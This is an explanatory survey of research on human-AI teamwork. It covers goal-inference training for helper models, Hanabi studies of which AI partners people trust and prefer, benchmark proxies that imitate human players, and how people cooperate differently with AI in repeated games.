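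Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained a small language model to make better predictions. The model watches someone do household tasks and lists several possible goals, with a probability for each. Its reward is

$R = \sum_i q_i \log\left[P(a \mid m_i, s)\,P(m_i)\right] - \sum_i q_i \log q_i$

where $m_i$ is a possible goal and $q_i$ the probability the model gives it. $P(m_i)$ is how plausible the goal is in general, and $P(a \mid m_i, s)$ is how likely the person's actions $a$ would be in situation $s$ with that goal. For household tasks, another language model estimates both of these. Nobody has to label what the person was actually thinking.

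Suppose setting the table and loading the dishwasher are equally likely goals at first. The person's actions so far have a probability of 0.4 if the goal is to set the table and 0.1 if it is to load the dishwasher. Bayes' rule then gives setting the table a probability of 80%. A model that assigns 80% to the table and 20% to the dishwasher gets a reward of −1.39. A model that assigns 100% to the table gets −1.61, as does one that assigns 50% to each. The reward therefore discourages both overconfidence and excessive doubt. This matters because a helper wastes time if it commits to the wrong goal too early.

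Twelve people tried the system in a simulated home. Help based on the trained model's guesses about their goals made them 19.7% faster than working alone, compared with 2.6% for the same model before training. Help based on guesses from Google's Gemini 3 Flash made them 23.4% faster, which was not significantly different from the trained model's result. The helper planned the same way each time, so the improvement came from better guesses about people's goals.

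A partner model can therefore make a human-agent team faster if it predicts the person well and the agent can act usefully on the prediction. The experiment was small, with twelve people and four tasks, and did not measure whether participants felt understood. The *MindZero* paper also warns that such systems could be misused for manipulation or profiling, but its experiment measured only how much they helped.

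### Which partners people prefer

In Hanabi, people do not necessarily like a partner that scores well. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play with two AI partners without knowing which was which. One followed hand-written rules based on common human conventions, and the other had learned through Other-Play.

Siu and colleagues found no statistical difference between the two partners' scores, but people preferred the rule-based one. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, participants found the learned agent unpredictable, unreliable and untrustworthy, and felt negatively about it even when the team scored well.

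The same group tested more agents in a larger study. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) had 241 people play four games with each of two bots from a pool of eight. After each set of games, people rated the bot on qualities such as trust, predictability and whether it understood their intentions. They earned a dollar for each point of their average score, which gave them a financial reason to value a partner that scored well.

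People now rated the learned agents trained with off-belief learning higher than the rule-based ones. They rated the Other-Play agent about the same as the rule-based agent preferred in 2021. So the earlier result did not reflect a general dislike of learned partners.

The team's score correlated only weakly with how people rated the bot (0.20, excluding a bot that moved at random). An agent's average score with unrelated AI agents correlated even less with people's ratings (0.05), which is a problem for researchers who use such scores to predict whether people will want to play with an agent. The Other-Play agent and a similar one called Any-Play had the best scores with unrelated agents but got low ratings.

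Obvious mistakes seem to be part of the explanation. Participants could press a button when their partner made a questionable move. Of the presses that followed a played card, 43% came after the bot played a card it should have known was unplayable. Other-Play and Any-Play made this mistake more often with AI partners than most other bots did.

Siu and colleagues also estimate that if a bot discarded cards it knew to be playable one percentage point more often, its rating would fall by 9 points out of 35. That estimate goes well beyond the data, because all the agents except the random bot made this mistake on between 0% and 0.5% of moves. With only seven bots besides the random one, it is also hard to separate the effect of this mistake from the effects of their other differences.

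People may reasonably object to a good move. A player who cannot see why a partner made a risky play cannot tell it from a blunder, and may stop trusting the partner's hints. Siu and colleagues suggest training agents to avoid moves that look irrational, or telling people the reasons beforehand. The first option could lower the team's score, but a team that trusts its hints might recover some of the lost points.

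### Programs that stand in for people

Testing with people is slow and hard to repeat exactly. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) therefore trained human proxies, programs that imitate human Hanabi players, for their *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They used 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. They released only 3,079 of these games, to encourage methods that need little human data. They keep the proxies on their own server so that nobody can train an agent against them.

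As with the language models that copied an expert, imitation alone was not enough. In three-player games, the imitators lost all their lives and scored zero about 70% of the time. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore trained them further through self-play with the loss

$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, D_{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{imitation}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{proxy}}\right)$

The first term is a standard reinforcement learning loss, which improves the score. The second penalises the proxy for moving away from the imitator's human-like style, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. After this training, fewer than 1% of games ended with a score of zero.

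To check that the proxies still played like people, Dizdarević and colleagues had them predict moves in human games they had not seen. The move a proxy rated most probable matched the human's move 63% of the time in two-player games and about 44% in three-player games. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did and had about as much information about the cards they played. The table gives average scores with the proxies.

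| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 4 | 21.04 | not tested |
| Trained to play with an imitator of the released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given a description of human conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without it | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Imitator of the released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| The proxies themselves | 22.76 | 20.86 |

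The off-belief agent did best in two-player games, although its training included no human games. The language model DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games, compared with 1,000 for the others. Chirra and colleagues found that agents of this kind did badly with a different bot that follows popular human conventions, so results with one stand-in for human players may not carry over to another. All the games used to build the proxies came from players who use one family of conventions. The proxies therefore represent enthusiasts who share a system, not beginners like most laboratory participants.

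Within a game, the proxies remember the moves so far and can respond when a move does not fit their conventions. But their weights stay fixed and they carry nothing over to the next game, so they cannot adjust to a partner between games as a person can. If Ann is a person, and Ben misreads her hint and the team loses a life, she may hint more plainly in the next game, ask what he thought she meant, or decide that he cannot follow hints at all.

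As a result, a fixed proxy can test whether an agent adapts to a humanlike player, but not whether the two would adapt to each other. For instance, it cannot show both partners repeatedly switching to the other's convention, or a person giving up on an agent that would have improved. The proxies also learned from games between people, so the data do not show how people change their play when their partner is an AI. Dizdarević and colleagues leave games between people and the proxies to future work.

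*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) replaced the human partner with a simulated person who gave vague instructions, such as "Can you get that?" An assistant had to work out which keys the simulated person needed. Fifty-two people played the assistant, and the best language models did about as well. The models that matched them had seven worked examples, while people had the shorter instructions given to a weaker version of the system. The simulated person followed a script, so neither the human assistants nor the models could influence how it gave instructions.

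### Meeting the same partner again

People in these experiments play only a few games with each partner. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had people play three games with each agent, and Siu and colleagues had people play four and discarded the first. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes a Hanabi study in which 94 people each played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent. The paper calls this a limited form of repetition compared with a long-term partnership.

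Robotics researchers have studied two-way adaptation for longer. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) reviews this work. In a 2016 study by Nikolaidis and colleagues, for example, 69 people took part in a table-carrying task with a robot designed for mutual adaptation. A person and a robot who have to agree on how to carry a table face much the same problem as two players with different conventions, but they can misunderstand each other in far fewer ways than in a conversation.

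With language models, repetition helped people understand the speaker that Vaduguru and colleagues trained to be brief, but not GPT-5.2 in the basket game. These games lasted minutes, so they can show that a pair develops a shared vocabulary, but not whether a model someone uses daily for months comes to understand that person better.

People also treat an AI differently from a person when they play with it repeatedly. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) compared how people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with an AI and with another person. When partners could talk before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI. With another person, 40% of people used tit-for-tat, the most common strategy. With the AI, nobody appeared to use tit-for-tat, and 40% cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15% of people with a human partner.

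Talking mattered more than whether the partner was a person or an AI, and one exchange before the first round was enough to raise cooperation with the AI. People's messages to the AI contained more reasoning about payoffs and more discussion of whether promises were credible than their messages to other people, which were short.

An agent that learns about people from records of how they treat each other would expect many of its partners to retaliate after a defection, but a large share of those partners would keep cooperating. It would have to learn how people behave towards an AI by playing with them.
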